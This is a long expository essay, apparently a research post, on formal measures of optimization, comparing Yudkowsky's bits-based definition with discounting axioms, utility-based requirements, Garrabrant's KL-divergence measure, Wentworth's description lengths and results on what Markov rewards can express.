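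Anyone measuring optimization could reasonably reject some of these conditions. Altair's reply conflicts with sensitivity, since he thinks the first state doesn't matter once we know the later ones. It also conflicts with tail robustness, because it makes only the distant future matter. The rule of steady improvement violates independence. For example, suppose one history begins with 1 bit and then 1 bit, and another begins with 0 bits and then 2. If both continue at 1 bit forever, only the second ever gets worse, so the rule ranks the first higher. If both continue at 2 bits forever, neither gets worse, so the rule ranks them equally.

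The theorem therefore shows what someone who discounts is committed to, but not that measuring optimization requires discounting. It also requires a continuum of states, such as the heights of a probe in a crater, so it doesn't apply to the eight states of the room. The ranking of histories it starts from also contains more information than a ranking of states. Two observers could agree on the value of every state and satisfy all the conditions, but disagree about X and Y because one uses a discount factor of 0.7 and the other uses 0.8.

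Bounded utility matters here because a score in bits has no upper limit when there is no highest rank, or when the top ranks become ever less likely. *The optimization toolbox* suggests that exponential growth over time is an extremely common pattern. If a history scores 1, 2, 4, 8, ... bits at successive steps, its discounted sum is finite only when the discount factor γ is below 1/2. In the version by Bleichrodt and colleagues, tail robustness excludes histories with an infinite sum, and it does so without using values or the discount factor.

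### When chance and time come together

Koopmans's programs involve no chance. Epstein (1983) carried the postulates over to a setting with chance and obtained stronger results about impatience and the form of the utility function. Pitis later asked whether a rational agent in reinforcement learning has to discount at a fixed rate. In Pitis's framework, preferences apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy, along with lotteries over such pairs. Four of the seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others are:

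- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the ranking of later plans is the same before and after the agent takes an action.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

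From the first six axioms it follows that the utility U of taking action a in state s, and then following a policy, is

U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected utility from the next state on)

R works like a reward. Γ replaces the discount factor, but it can vary with the state and action and can sometimes exceed 1. Horizon continuity, the seventh axiom, ensures discounting only in the long run.

Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show why a fixed discount factor can fail. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The walker can also climb down one level at a time but never back up, and Pitis assigns utilities to several such mixed routes. With a fixed factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the mixed routes and the low path give −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order.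 The same reversal happens with any other fixed factor below 1, even though the original utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

The problem disappears if we only want to find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, there are rewards that make the best policy optimal and give it the right value. But these rewards may rank the other policies in the wrong order, which matters for measuring optimization because we usually have to rank policies that aren't the best possible ones.

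### Measuring without discounting

One alternative is to score a history by its average reward per step over the long run, which is 1 bit for X and 2 for Y. Another is Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The same test can be used to compare two histories, and it ranks Y above X because Y scores higher for every γ above 3/4. When the tidiest state's value rises to 6, Y still scores higher for every γ above 6/7.

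Y wins whatever the values are, as long as the second-best state ranks above the fourth-best, because the endless later hours outweigh any fixed lead from the first hour as γ approaches 1. So when histories settle in differently ranked states, only the final state matters under both criteria, as Altair holds. Bowling and colleagues use a single criterion for the discounted, average-reward and episodic cases. They check whether one policy's expected sum after n steps is at least as high as another's for every n from some point on. This criterion also puts Y ahead when the rewards are bits.

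The values matter again if two histories settle in the same state. Suppose one room starts in the tidiest state, moves to the messiest, and then stays in the second-tidiest. Another starts in the second-tidiest state, moves to the fourth-tidiest, and then returns to the second-tidiest forever. Their long-run averages are equal, but for discount factors close to 1, the first room ranks higher than the second if the tidiest state is worth 6 and lower if it is worth 2.5.

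Two histories that keep alternating between the tidiest and the messiest state also have equal averages, even if they start in different states. The Blackwell criterion ranks the one that starts in the tidiest state higher, for every discount factor below 1. This seems a weak reason to call that robot the stronger optimizer, because in the long run both robots spend the same share of time in each state.

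### Ordering whole histories

At the end of his post, Bagiński suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states produces an ordering of whole histories, at least approximately. If one history's state is at least as good as another's at every step, it should clearly rank at least as high overall. This rule doesn't rank X against Y, so a complete ordering needs more than this rule.

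Histories of equal length can be ranked without adding numbers. One way is to compare their final states first and use earlier states only to break ties, working backwards as far as necessary. This ranks any two histories and agrees with Altair's reply whenever the final states differ, but it also lets the slightest improvement in the final state outweigh a hundred bad hours before it. Ranking histories by their best or worst state doesn't need numerical values either, though it produces more ties. The difficulty is therefore in justifying a particular ordering, since complete orderings are easy to construct.

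Given such an ordering and a reference distribution over whole histories, we can apply absolute optimization once to the entire history. The history's tail mass is the reference probability of a history at least as good. The room that stays perfectly tidy for ten hours because nothing disturbs it then scores 3 bits instead of 30, since the reference process produces an equally tidy history one time in eight.

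We can compare X and Y using only the first two hours. If the reference process draws each hour's state at random, there are 64 equally likely histories.

| Histories ranked by | Tail mass, X | Bits, X | Tail mass, Y | Bits, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, then first state | 25/64 | 1.36 | 16/64 | 2 |
| Best state | 15/64 | 2.09 | 28/64 | 1.19 |
| Worst state | 16/64 | 2 | 64/64 | 0 |

Each score again measures how often the reference process does at least as well, without using a discount factor or adding bits over time. Which robot scores better depends on how the histories are ordered.

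Ordering histories also makes it easier to cheat by choosing an ordering to fit whatever the system did. Dovetail's wiki page *Defining optimization* calls this trick "trivial optimization targets" and doesn't treat it as a serious threat to the definition. Ordering states limits the trick, because a system that returns to an earlier state can't have moved up at every step in any ordering. That limit disappears with histories, because an ordering can rank any of the room's roughly one billion ten-hour histories at the top.

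Pitis raises a different problem for rankings of histories. Suppose a robot carries a vase across the room and nearly drops it. The history contains only the safe arrival, and it isn't clear whether to judge the robot by what happened or by what could have happened. The history is enough to judge the result, but to judge the robot, the builder needs to know how often it would have dropped the vase, which means comparing lotteries over histories. If he ranks robots by their average bits, the distances between histories matter, and those distances again depend on his reference distribution and on the logarithm.

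## Do reasonable requirements on a measure lead back to expected utility?

The scores considered so far are built from an ordering, plus whatever is needed to turn ranks into numbers. Another approach is to assume that the states already have utilities and look for a measure of optimization that provides information the utilities alone don't. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried this in two LessWrong posts in 2023. They took Claude Shannon's information theory as their model. It derives a new quantity, information in bits, from a probability distribution, and they hoped to derive an amount of optimization from a utility function in a similar way.

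The first post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives a reason for using utilities. Intuitively, an agent that achieves the second-best of three outcomes has optimized more if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Bits don't reflect this difference. If the reference distribution makes the three outcomes equally likely, the second-best scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits in both cases.

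### Seven requirements

The second post, *Optimisation Measures*, lists what a good measure should do. Let p be the reference distribution, q and r two lotteries that agents might bring about, and E_q(u) the expected utility of q. The authors want a score OP(p, q, u) that meets six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: the score never jumps when p, q or u changes slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
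3. Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every number β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q(u) = E_p(u).
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q(u) > E_r(u).
6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

The second and third requirements are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. The fourth and fifth make the score positive when the agent raises expected utility above the reference and negative when the agent lowers it below the reference. The sixth makes a lottery's score the average score of its possible outcomes, just as Shannon's entropy is the average information in a message.

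The seventh requirement, an informal one, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure would be weird if its score depended heavily on an outcome that never happens. To be interesting, it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, and it "definitely shouldn't just recapitulate expected utility".

Taken literally, the formal requirements contradict each other if u can give every outcome the same utility. Multiplying any utility function by smaller and smaller positive numbers never changes its score (requirement 2), so its score must equal that of the utility function that is 0 everywhere (requirement 1). Requirement 4 makes that score 0, so every score would be 0, which requirement 5 forbids. Excluding constant utility functions, which give an agent nothing to optimize anyway, resolves the contradiction.

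### What the six formal requirements allow

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove in Proposition 1 that a measure meets the first six requirements exactly when it is the expected value of a suitably rescaled version of u.

The proof starts with requirement 6. Any lottery over finitely many outcomes is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score is the average of their scores. Write v(x) for the score of reaching outcome x for certain. Then

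OP(p, q, u) = E_q(v)

Since v gives each outcome a number, it is formally a utility function too. By requirements 2 and 3, it stays the same when someone changes the unit or zero point of u. By requirement 5, it ranks lotteries in the same order as u does. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, according to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, so v = ku + c for some k > 0. Finally, an agent that merely reproduces the reference distribution leaves expected utility unchanged, so requirement 4 gives E_p(v) = 0 and therefore c = −kE_p(u). The result is

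OP(p, q, u) = k · [E_q(u) − E_p(u)]

The factor k can depend on p and u but not on q. Conversely, any measure of this form meets the six requirements if k varies continuously, does not depend on the zero point of u, and halves when all the utilities double.

This leaves little freedom, as the rocket example shows. Suppose the engineer assigns utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to the four states and uses the old rocket as her reference. The old rocket's expected utility is 0.248, agent 1's is 0.55 and agent 2's is 0.891, so the agents' gains over it are 0.302 and 0.643. She can still choose the unit for these gains. A commenter on the first post suggested using either the standard deviation of utility under the reference or the largest gain anyone could make over the reference.

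| Unit | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility difference between s1 and s4 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of the old rocket's utility | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Largest possible gain over the old rocket | 0.40 | 0.86 |

In each row, agent 2's score is about 2.1 times agent 1's. A different reference distribution would change the zero point and perhaps the unit, but it could not reverse the ranking, although it could when she averaged bits.

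Another commenter doubted that the unit matters when all the agents have the same utility function. The unit would matter for comparing agents with different goals, but the commenter gave an example where it isn't clear what the comparison should show. Two agents are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. A measure could rate them equally because they are equally capable, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. One of the authors replied that the agent with the easy goal probably has more optimization power, but admitted that such comparisons can be unfair.

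The authors call the proposition "moderately strong evidence", not a proof, that no interesting measure meets the six requirements, because a clever choice of k might still produce one. They also suggest requiring that, in a process with several stages, the score for going from p₁ to p₃ equal the sum of the scores for going from p₁ to p₂ and from p₂ to p₃. With this added to the other six, k can no longer depend on the reference distribution, because each stage starts from a different one. That rules out both of the commenter's units. The gap between the best and worst outcomes could still serve as the unit, but an outcome that never happens could widen it, which is the kind of weirdness the authors wanted to avoid.

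The proposition assumes, in requirement 5, that the measure ranks agents by expected utility. The other requirements only ensure that the differences between scores match the differences between expected utilities. So the proof shows what follows if we already accept expected utility as the standard, but it gives a defender of the ordinal definition no reason to accept requirement 5.

### Which requirements bits break

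Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over a lottery, meets requirements 2 and 3 because it uses only the order of the utilities, and requirement 6 because it is an average. It does not meet the other three.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show this for strict monotonicity with three outcomes that are equally likely under the reference and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One agent always gets the middle outcome. Another has an even chance of the worst and the best.

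| | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | log₂(3/2) = 0.58 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | ½ · log₂ 3 = 0.79 |

The first agent has the higher expected utility, but the second has more bits.

The same outcomes show the other two failures. The reference process averages 0.72 bits, although under requirement 4 it should score 0. If we gradually raise the utility of the worst outcome from 0 to 3, the first agent's score stays at 0.58 bits until the worst and middle outcomes tie, then drops to 0.

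Any measure that uses only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities will fail monotonicity in some cases, whatever function of the tail mass replaces the logarithm. Suppose the middle outcome has a utility of 1 instead of 3. The gamble now has the higher expected utility, 2 against 1, although the order of the three outcomes is unchanged. Such a measure must give the same two scores in both cases, so it breaks requirement 5 in at least one of them.

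A commenter on the first post proposed a variant that illustrates this. It takes the bits an agent scores against the reference distribution and subtracts the bits it would score if its own lottery were the reference. The agent that always reaches the middle outcome scores nothing against itself, so it stays at 0.58 bits. The gambling agent scores half a bit against itself, so it drops to 0.29. The reference process scores 0. The variant ranks the two agents correctly when the middle outcome is worth 3 but incorrectly when that outcome is worth 1.

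Bits therefore break requirement 5 because they leave out the distances between outcomes, as an ordinal measure is meant to. The paper acknowledges this when it calls its requirements "utility function-centric". The example is a good reason not to use bits to choose between gambles if we know the utilities, but it doesn't show that bits fail to measure movement up an ordering.

The jump at a tie is harder to dismiss, because it affects people who care only about the ordering. Suppose the engineer can't decide whether losing one pebble makes a flight worse or leaves it tied with a perfect one. If perfect flights are rare and flights that lose one pebble are common, her answer could change the score of a perfect flight by several bits.

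### Weighting the bits by utility

In their first post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the bits but make them depend on utilities. Instead of the tail mass, they used the share of reference expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x, counting utility from the worst outcome upward:

OP(x) = −log₂ ( Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(worst)] over every y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y )

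Subtracting the worst utility makes the score independent of the zero point, and taking a ratio makes it independent of the unit. But the variant conflicts with the intuition that motivated the project. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so with three outcomes, the best and second-best always make up the entire total. The second-best outcome therefore scores 0 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

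The paper rejects the variant for a different reason. It argues that adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the score arbitrarily low, because almost all the expected utility would then come from avoiding that outcome. The score does depend on such an outcome, but under the paper's own formula it rises. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. When an outcome with probability 0 and utility −1,000 is added, it scores 1.58 bits. The outcomes that do happen are now all about equally far above the worst one, so their utility weights are nearly equal and the variant is almost the same as Yudkowsky's original measure.

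A commenter proposed measuring utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. One of the authors replied that this would require dividing by zero, since the reference distribution's expected gain over itself is 0.

Altair had run into a similar problem in 2012, when he considered dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size, because he wanted constant optimization to mean exponential growth in expected utility. Applied to two lotteries, his formula becomes [E_q(u) − E_p(u)] / |E_p(u)|. For the agent that always achieves the middle outcome, this is (3 − 2.33) / 2.33 = 0.29, but adding 100 to every utility reduces it to 0.007. The result changes because utilities have no true zero, and percentages are meaningful only on a scale that has one.

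### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The remaining option is to give up one of the formal requirements. The second post presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops convex-linearity. His measure scores an agent by the smallest change to the reference distribution that would produce a result at least as good as the agent's.

To measure disturbance, the authors use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, although they note that other measures are possible. For two distributions p and r it is

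D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / r(x) )

If someone designs an efficient code for messages drawn from r, but the messages actually come from p, this is the average number of extra bits per message. It is 0 only when p and r are the same, and swapping p and r generally changes it. When an agent improves on the reference, Garrabrant's measure is

OP(p, q, u) = the smallest D(p‖r) among all lotteries r with E_r(u) ≥ E_q(u)

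In the three-outcome example, the agent that always achieves the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. The lottery closest to the reference with this expected utility gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence is

⅓ · log₂ 2 + ⅓ · log₂ 1 + ⅓ · log₂(2/3) = 0.14 bits

so this is the agent's score. The agent's own lottery is much further from the reference, but the extra disturbance earns no credit because a smaller one would have been just as good.

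When an agent makes things worse, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would raise its lottery's expected utility to the reference's.

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Reference distribution | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.58 | infinite |

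In the table, Garrabrant's scores rise with expected utility, whereas Yudkowsky's fall over the first three rows. But the increases in Garrabrant's scores are not proportional to the increases in expected utility. Raising expected utility from 2.33 to 3 adds 0.14 bits, while raising it to 4 adds infinitely many, because a lottery that never yields the worst or middle outcome is infinitely far from a reference that often does.

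Measuring the divergence in the other direction, as D(r‖p), would avoid this infinity. The best outcome would then score log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure. But states that the reference never reaches would again get infinite scores. Garrabrant's direction avoids those infinite scores. Against the baseline without any rocket, where both of the engineer's designs had infinitely many bits, agent 1 scores log₂(1 / 0.45) = 1.15 bits and agent 2 scores log₂(1 / 0.109) = 3.20 bits, with the same utilities as before.

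Without convex-linearity, a lottery's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. The paper compares this to having Shannon's entropy without his notion of information. So the engineer can score a rocket design, but not by scoring each flight and averaging the results. This may suit her, since she wants to compare designs, but it moves the measure further from Altair's definition, which concerns the path of a single system.

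For a fixed reference and utility function, Garrabrant's measure ranks all agents that improve on the reference by their expected utility. The paper states that strict monotonicity also holds for agents that make things worse, but their scores depend on the whole lottery, so their ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility. For example, a 30% chance of the worst outcome and a 70% chance of the middle one has an expected utility of 2.1, higher than the even gamble's 2, but it scores −0.023, lower than the gamble's −0.020.

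Among agents that improve on the reference, the measure can still provide information that expected utility doesn't when the reference changes, because it depends on how hard a given gain is to obtain from that reference. If most of the reference probability is already on good outcomes, the same increase in expected utility may require a larger disturbance. But if two rockets both improve on the same reference, the one with the higher expected utility always ranks higher on the measure.

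### Wentworth's description lengths

John Wentworth connects utilities and bits differently in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). He proposes that optimizing a system means reducing the average number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. Someone who wants a house can use a code that has short descriptions for states of the world with a house and long ones for states with only piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the description.

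Every utility function corresponds to such a code. Give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility:

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

An efficient code for this distribution uses −log₂ m(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits to describe x. The average length under an agent's lottery q is therefore log₂ Z − E_q(u). Since Z is the same for all agents, the agent whose outcomes have the shortest average description has the highest expected utility.

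With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25. The certain middle outcome takes 1.64 bits to describe and the even gamble takes 2.64 on average. This 1-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities represents the same preferences but makes the difference 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that these bits are just units of utility and so don't measure an amount of optimization. Wentworth had noted the free scale factor himself, and he mainly wanted to find a new interpretation of utility maximization.

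His interpretation comes from splitting the average length into two parts:

average length = H(q) + D(q‖m)

Here H(q) is Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and D(q‖m) measures how far the agent's lottery is from the target distribution m. A utility maximizer therefore makes the world more predictable and more like a particular model. In the example, the two lotteries are equally far from m, at 1.64 bits, and the gamble's description is longer only because the gamble has 1 bit of entropy.

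A commenter objected that an agent with full control would make the best outcome certain, which reduces the entropy to 0 without matching m. The second part alone determines the choice only when the agent can't change the entropy. Wentworth answered that one can always add extra variables to the description to keep the total entropy fixed. For example, if an agent chooses between tossing a coin and rolling a die, one can describe the world as if both happened and the agent only chose which result to use. MacDermott later commented that the same expression appears in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes agents as reducing the mismatch between their preferences and what they expect to happen.

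### Difficulty and desirability

The commenter localdeity tested Wentworth's proposal with a wall of 100 cubbyholes, in ten rows of ten, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. Each goal narrows the possible arrangements by the same amount, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because one could use it for something else, so a description of the whole world would include the energy used to lift the rocks. Localdeity wasn't convinced, because turning one huge stone die to a chosen side might take as much energy as turning a thousand small ones, yet the small dice have vastly more possible arrangements.

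Another commenter used the distinction between difficulty and desirability to object to requirements 4 and 5. Suppose a person wants to maximize her expected income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher optimization score, even though the robbery is harder. One of the authors found the objection reasonable but offered the opposite intuition that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit, so a hard robbery that brings in little money isn't impressive. In another reply, one of the authors thought that requirements 4 and 5 could probably be dropped, but that this would require an argument about what the measure is for.

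Yudkowsky's measure doesn't satisfy this objection either. If the ordering ranks outcomes by income, the robbery ranks below the job and can't score more bits. Tail mass is the probability that the reference process does at least as well as the robber, and that includes taking the job. To credit the difficulty of the robbery itself, one would have to use the reference probability of that particular outcome. But then any sufficiently unlikely accident would count as a lot of optimization, and the ordering would play no part.

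### A measure of goal-directedness

Changing what the number measures might solve MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's problem with scale. A commenter on their first post suspected that real systems don't always choose the best option, but tend to choose better options more often. The absolute size of the utilities would then have a meaning, because it would show how large a difference between options has to be before the system reliably responds to it. One author asked where this scale would come from.

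*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids choosing one. For each level of expected utility, it constructs the maximum-entropy policy, which is the most random policy that achieves that level. Some of these policies respond weakly to differences in utility and others strongly. The paper then checks how well each policy predicts the system's behavior, and the best match determines the system's degree of goal-directedness toward that utility function. Changing the unit or zero point of the utilities doesn't change the score, because it only relabels the levels. The paper also proves that a system can't be goal-directed toward a utility function it has no way of affecting.

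This measure doesn't give agents a higher score for larger gains. If a system with two options always takes the better one, its score is the same whether the options differ by a penny or by a fortune, because the measure is scale-invariant. The score describes how well a goal explains the system's behaviour, so the engineer couldn't use it to tell which rocket brings back the more valuable load. The measure still starts from a utility function, and with three or more outcomes, an ordering alone isn't enough to construct the policies it needs.

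## Is the result the same as reward maximisation in reinforcement learning?

Bagiński's argument ends by treating the measurement of optimization as reward maximization. As algebra, this is correct. He scores an agent by

E[Ω(s₀)] + γ · E[Ω(s₁)] + γ² · E[Ω(s₂)] + …

where sₜ is the state at step t and Ω(sₜ) is its absolute optimization. An expected return has the same form, so one only has to rename each state's bits as its reward. On paper, a robot that keeps the room in the second-best of eight equally likely states earns a reward of 2 every hour.

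The bits take the place of the reward at a single step, not of the RL value function, which also counts what the state leads to. This fits ordinary usage, since Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that several sciences treat reward as a numerical proxy for the immediate worth of a state of affairs. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step, such as the current state and action.

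If the reference distribution changes over time, the same state can score differently at different times, which a Markov reward does not allow. The standard fix is to include the time in the state. In the example of the flatmate who might tidy the room anyway, "perfectly tidy after one hour" and "perfectly tidy after ten hours" become separate states, with rewards of 3 and 0.44. This turns eight room states into 80 over ten hours, and into infinitely many without a horizon.

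Because the rewards depend on the clock, they follow the state ordering within each hour but not from one hour to another. For example, if the flatmate hardly ever leaves the room nearly tidy, a nearly tidy room in the first hour scores almost 3 bits, far more than a perfectly tidy room in the tenth.

### Writing any reward in bits

The translation also works in the other direction. Suppose there are finitely many states with given rewards, and all histories have the same length. Three steps produce a reference distribution that gives the same rewards as bits, up to a constant:

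1. Subtract the lowest reward from all the rewards, so that the worst state gets 0.
2. Give each state a tail mass of 2^(−reward), using the new rewards.
3. From each tail mass, subtract the tail mass of the next better rank. The difference is the reference probability of that rank.

| State | Reward | After subtracting 1 | Tail mass | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
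| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Worst | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A higher reward gives a smaller tail mass, so every difference is positive, and together they add up to 1. States with equal rewards share a rank and can split its probability in any way. (Wentworth's link between utilities and description lengths is similar, but it uses the probabilities of single outcomes instead of tail masses.)

Doubling all the rewards never changes which of two policies has the higher expected return. But it turns rewards of 4, 1 and 0 into 8, 2 and 0, and the reference probabilities become 1/256, 63/256 and 3/4. Each tail mass is now the square of the old one, as if we had run the old reference process twice and kept the worse result. So even the complete ranking of policies doesn't determine whether the reference distribution describes one run of the reference process or the worse of two.

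Requiring that scores be in bits therefore excludes no state reward in this setting. It restricts the rewards only when someone fixes the reference independently of them. Suppose the builder records what happens to the room without a robot and finds the best state a quarter of the time, the middle state an eighth of the time and the worst state the rest of the time. The states then score 2, 1.42 and 0 bits. A robot that always achieves the middle state averages 1.42 bits, while one with an even chance of the best and worst states averages 1. With rewards of 5, 2 and 1, the order reverses, since the first robot averages 2 and the second averages 3. If scores must be in bits, the builder has to change either his rewards or his reference.

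The assumption that all histories have the same length matters because scores in bits are never negative. Suppose a robot receives −1 for every hour until it finishes tidying, and then the task ends. Adding 1 to each reward to make them non-negative gives every robot a total of 0, however slow it is. Treating "finished" as a permanent state with a reward of 0 avoids this. After the shift, each hour in that state earns 1 and each hour before it earns 0. With discounting, robots that finish sooner score higher, as they did under the original rewards.

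The method can also fail when the list of states is infinite. If the rewards are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, never reaching 1, the tail masses stay above 1/2. Half of the reference probability would then have to lie above every state on the list.

### What the numbers depend on

In reinforcement learning, the rewards are usually given as part of the problem, so a designer can assign the best state a reward of 5 without deriving that number from anything. Someone who measures in bits supplies an ordering and a reference distribution, which together determine the scores. Altair stresses in his introductory draft that the reference distribution describes the observer's expectations, not those of the optimizing process. People who disagree about a reward may just want different things, but people who agree on the ordering and disagree about the bits can look for the reason in their reference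 distributions.

For a single state, a score of 3 bits means the same thing in every task, but a reward of 3 does not, because multiplying all the rewards in one task by ten would not make its robots any better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* names this kind of universal scale as one of the attractions of Shannon's theory.

But Bagiński's measure adds up bits over time, and the sum often loses this meaning, as it did for the flat that stood empty for ten hours. Comparability between tasks is therefore a good reason to prefer bits to rewards when scoring a single state, but a weak one when summing scores over a whole history.

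The return does not require an agent. One can add up rewards along the path of a probe rolling into a crater, and a crater with steeper sides will have a higher return if its probes reach the floor sooner. But choosing the best policy requires a set of alternatives and something that chooses among them. In Bagiński's formula, the person measuring picks the agent with the highest sum from some class of agents. None of those agents has to receive the bits, know about them or try to increase them.

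### Reward as a representation of an ordering

Rewards can represent an ordering, although Bagiński contrasts the two. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues examine which goals fit this description. They start with a ranking of lotteries over finite histories and no numerical rewards. A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action.

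A ranking of lotteries can already express how large a preference is. Suppose the builder prefers history A to B and C to D. If he finds a coin toss between A and D as good as one between B and C, the gap between A and B must be as large as the gap between C and D. If the first gap were larger, he would prefer the toss that includes A. With a biased coin, he can similarly express that one gap is 0.9 times another.

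The paper's result requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, in addition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It says that adding the same transition t to the start of any two lotteries A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B. When γ(t) is 1, a coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" is exactly as good as one between "t, then B" and "A", so the person doesn't care which lottery comes after t.

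A reward then follows in a few lines. By the first four axioms, some utility function u represents the ranking. Set the utility of the empty history to 0. By the fifth axiom, for any histories h and k,

u(t, then h) − u(t, then k) = γ(t) · [u(h) − u(k)]

so u(t, then h) − γ(t) · u(h) is the same for every h. Call this quantity r(t). This gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Applying the formula repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. For example, if γ is always 0.9, a history with rewards of 3, 1 and 1 has a utility of 3 + 0.9 · (1 + 0.9 · 1) = 4.71. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking has a representation of this form if and only if it meets all five axioms.

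The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because each reward can then be set equal to the change in utility that the latest transition brings. But computing that reward could require remembering the whole history, which a limited agent or observer may not be able to do. The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest transition alone. The paper also shows that if γ(t) may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to the simpler condition that putting the same transition in front of two lotteries never changes their ranking. This condition resembles Koopmans's stationarity.

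The ranking determines these rewards up to a positive factor, so it also fixes their zero. In the undiscounted case, a transition has a negative reward if the person would rather have had the same history without it. In bits, the worst state scores zero and every other state scores above zero, so an extra hour in a very untidy room counts as a gain unless the room is in the worst state.

The numbers come from a ranking that contains more information than an ordering of states, as in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Koopmans. Two builders who rank the eight states of the room the same way can therefore end up with different rewards.

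### Orderings that no reward expresses

Whether rewards can express every goal depends on what counts as expressing one. If rewards only have to make a particular policy optimal, and that policy always chooses the same action in the same state, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter criterion: the rewards must rank all policies correctly. They point out that it is often impossible to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters too. Comparing optimizers also requires the stricter criterion.

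Abel and colleagues prove that there are rankings of policies that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, with no preference for any particular direction. A smaller version shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors in turn and may keep left or right in each. The builder accepts "left in both" and "right in both", but not a mixture. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first corridor, and c and d those in the second. Then the totals are

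accepted: a + c and b + d

rejected: a + d and b + c

The two accepted totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two rejected totals, so the accepted totals can't both be higher than both rejected ones. Discounting multiplies c and d by the same factor, so the two sums stay equal.

In another example, two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither of them ever reaches, so no reward can place one above the other. The paper also reports a test of how common such failures are. For each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, 200 random sets of acceptable policies were drawn and checked for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike.

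The check is a linear program that finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The answer can depend on the environment. Sometimes a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them.

Bowling and colleagues dispute how much these examples prove. In their framework, goals concern what happens, so a preference between two policies that always produce the same histories isn't a legitimate goal. But the corridor example violates their fifth axiom, because which side is better in the second corridor depends on what the robot did in the first. They mention later work by Abel and others that resolves such cases by adding the missing information to the state. If the state records which side the robot chose first, a reward for choosing that side again expresses the goal.

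Other goals can't be rescued so easily. Skalse and Abate consider agents with several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns. They prove that a single reward R can replace the rule only if the weighted sum

R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

does so for some fixed weights. This excludes most other rules, except in trivial cases. For instance, suppose the builder ranks robots by expected tidiness and uses electricity consumption only to break ties. If electricity has any weight at all, a large saving will outweigh a sufficiently small loss of tidiness. If it has none, ties remain.

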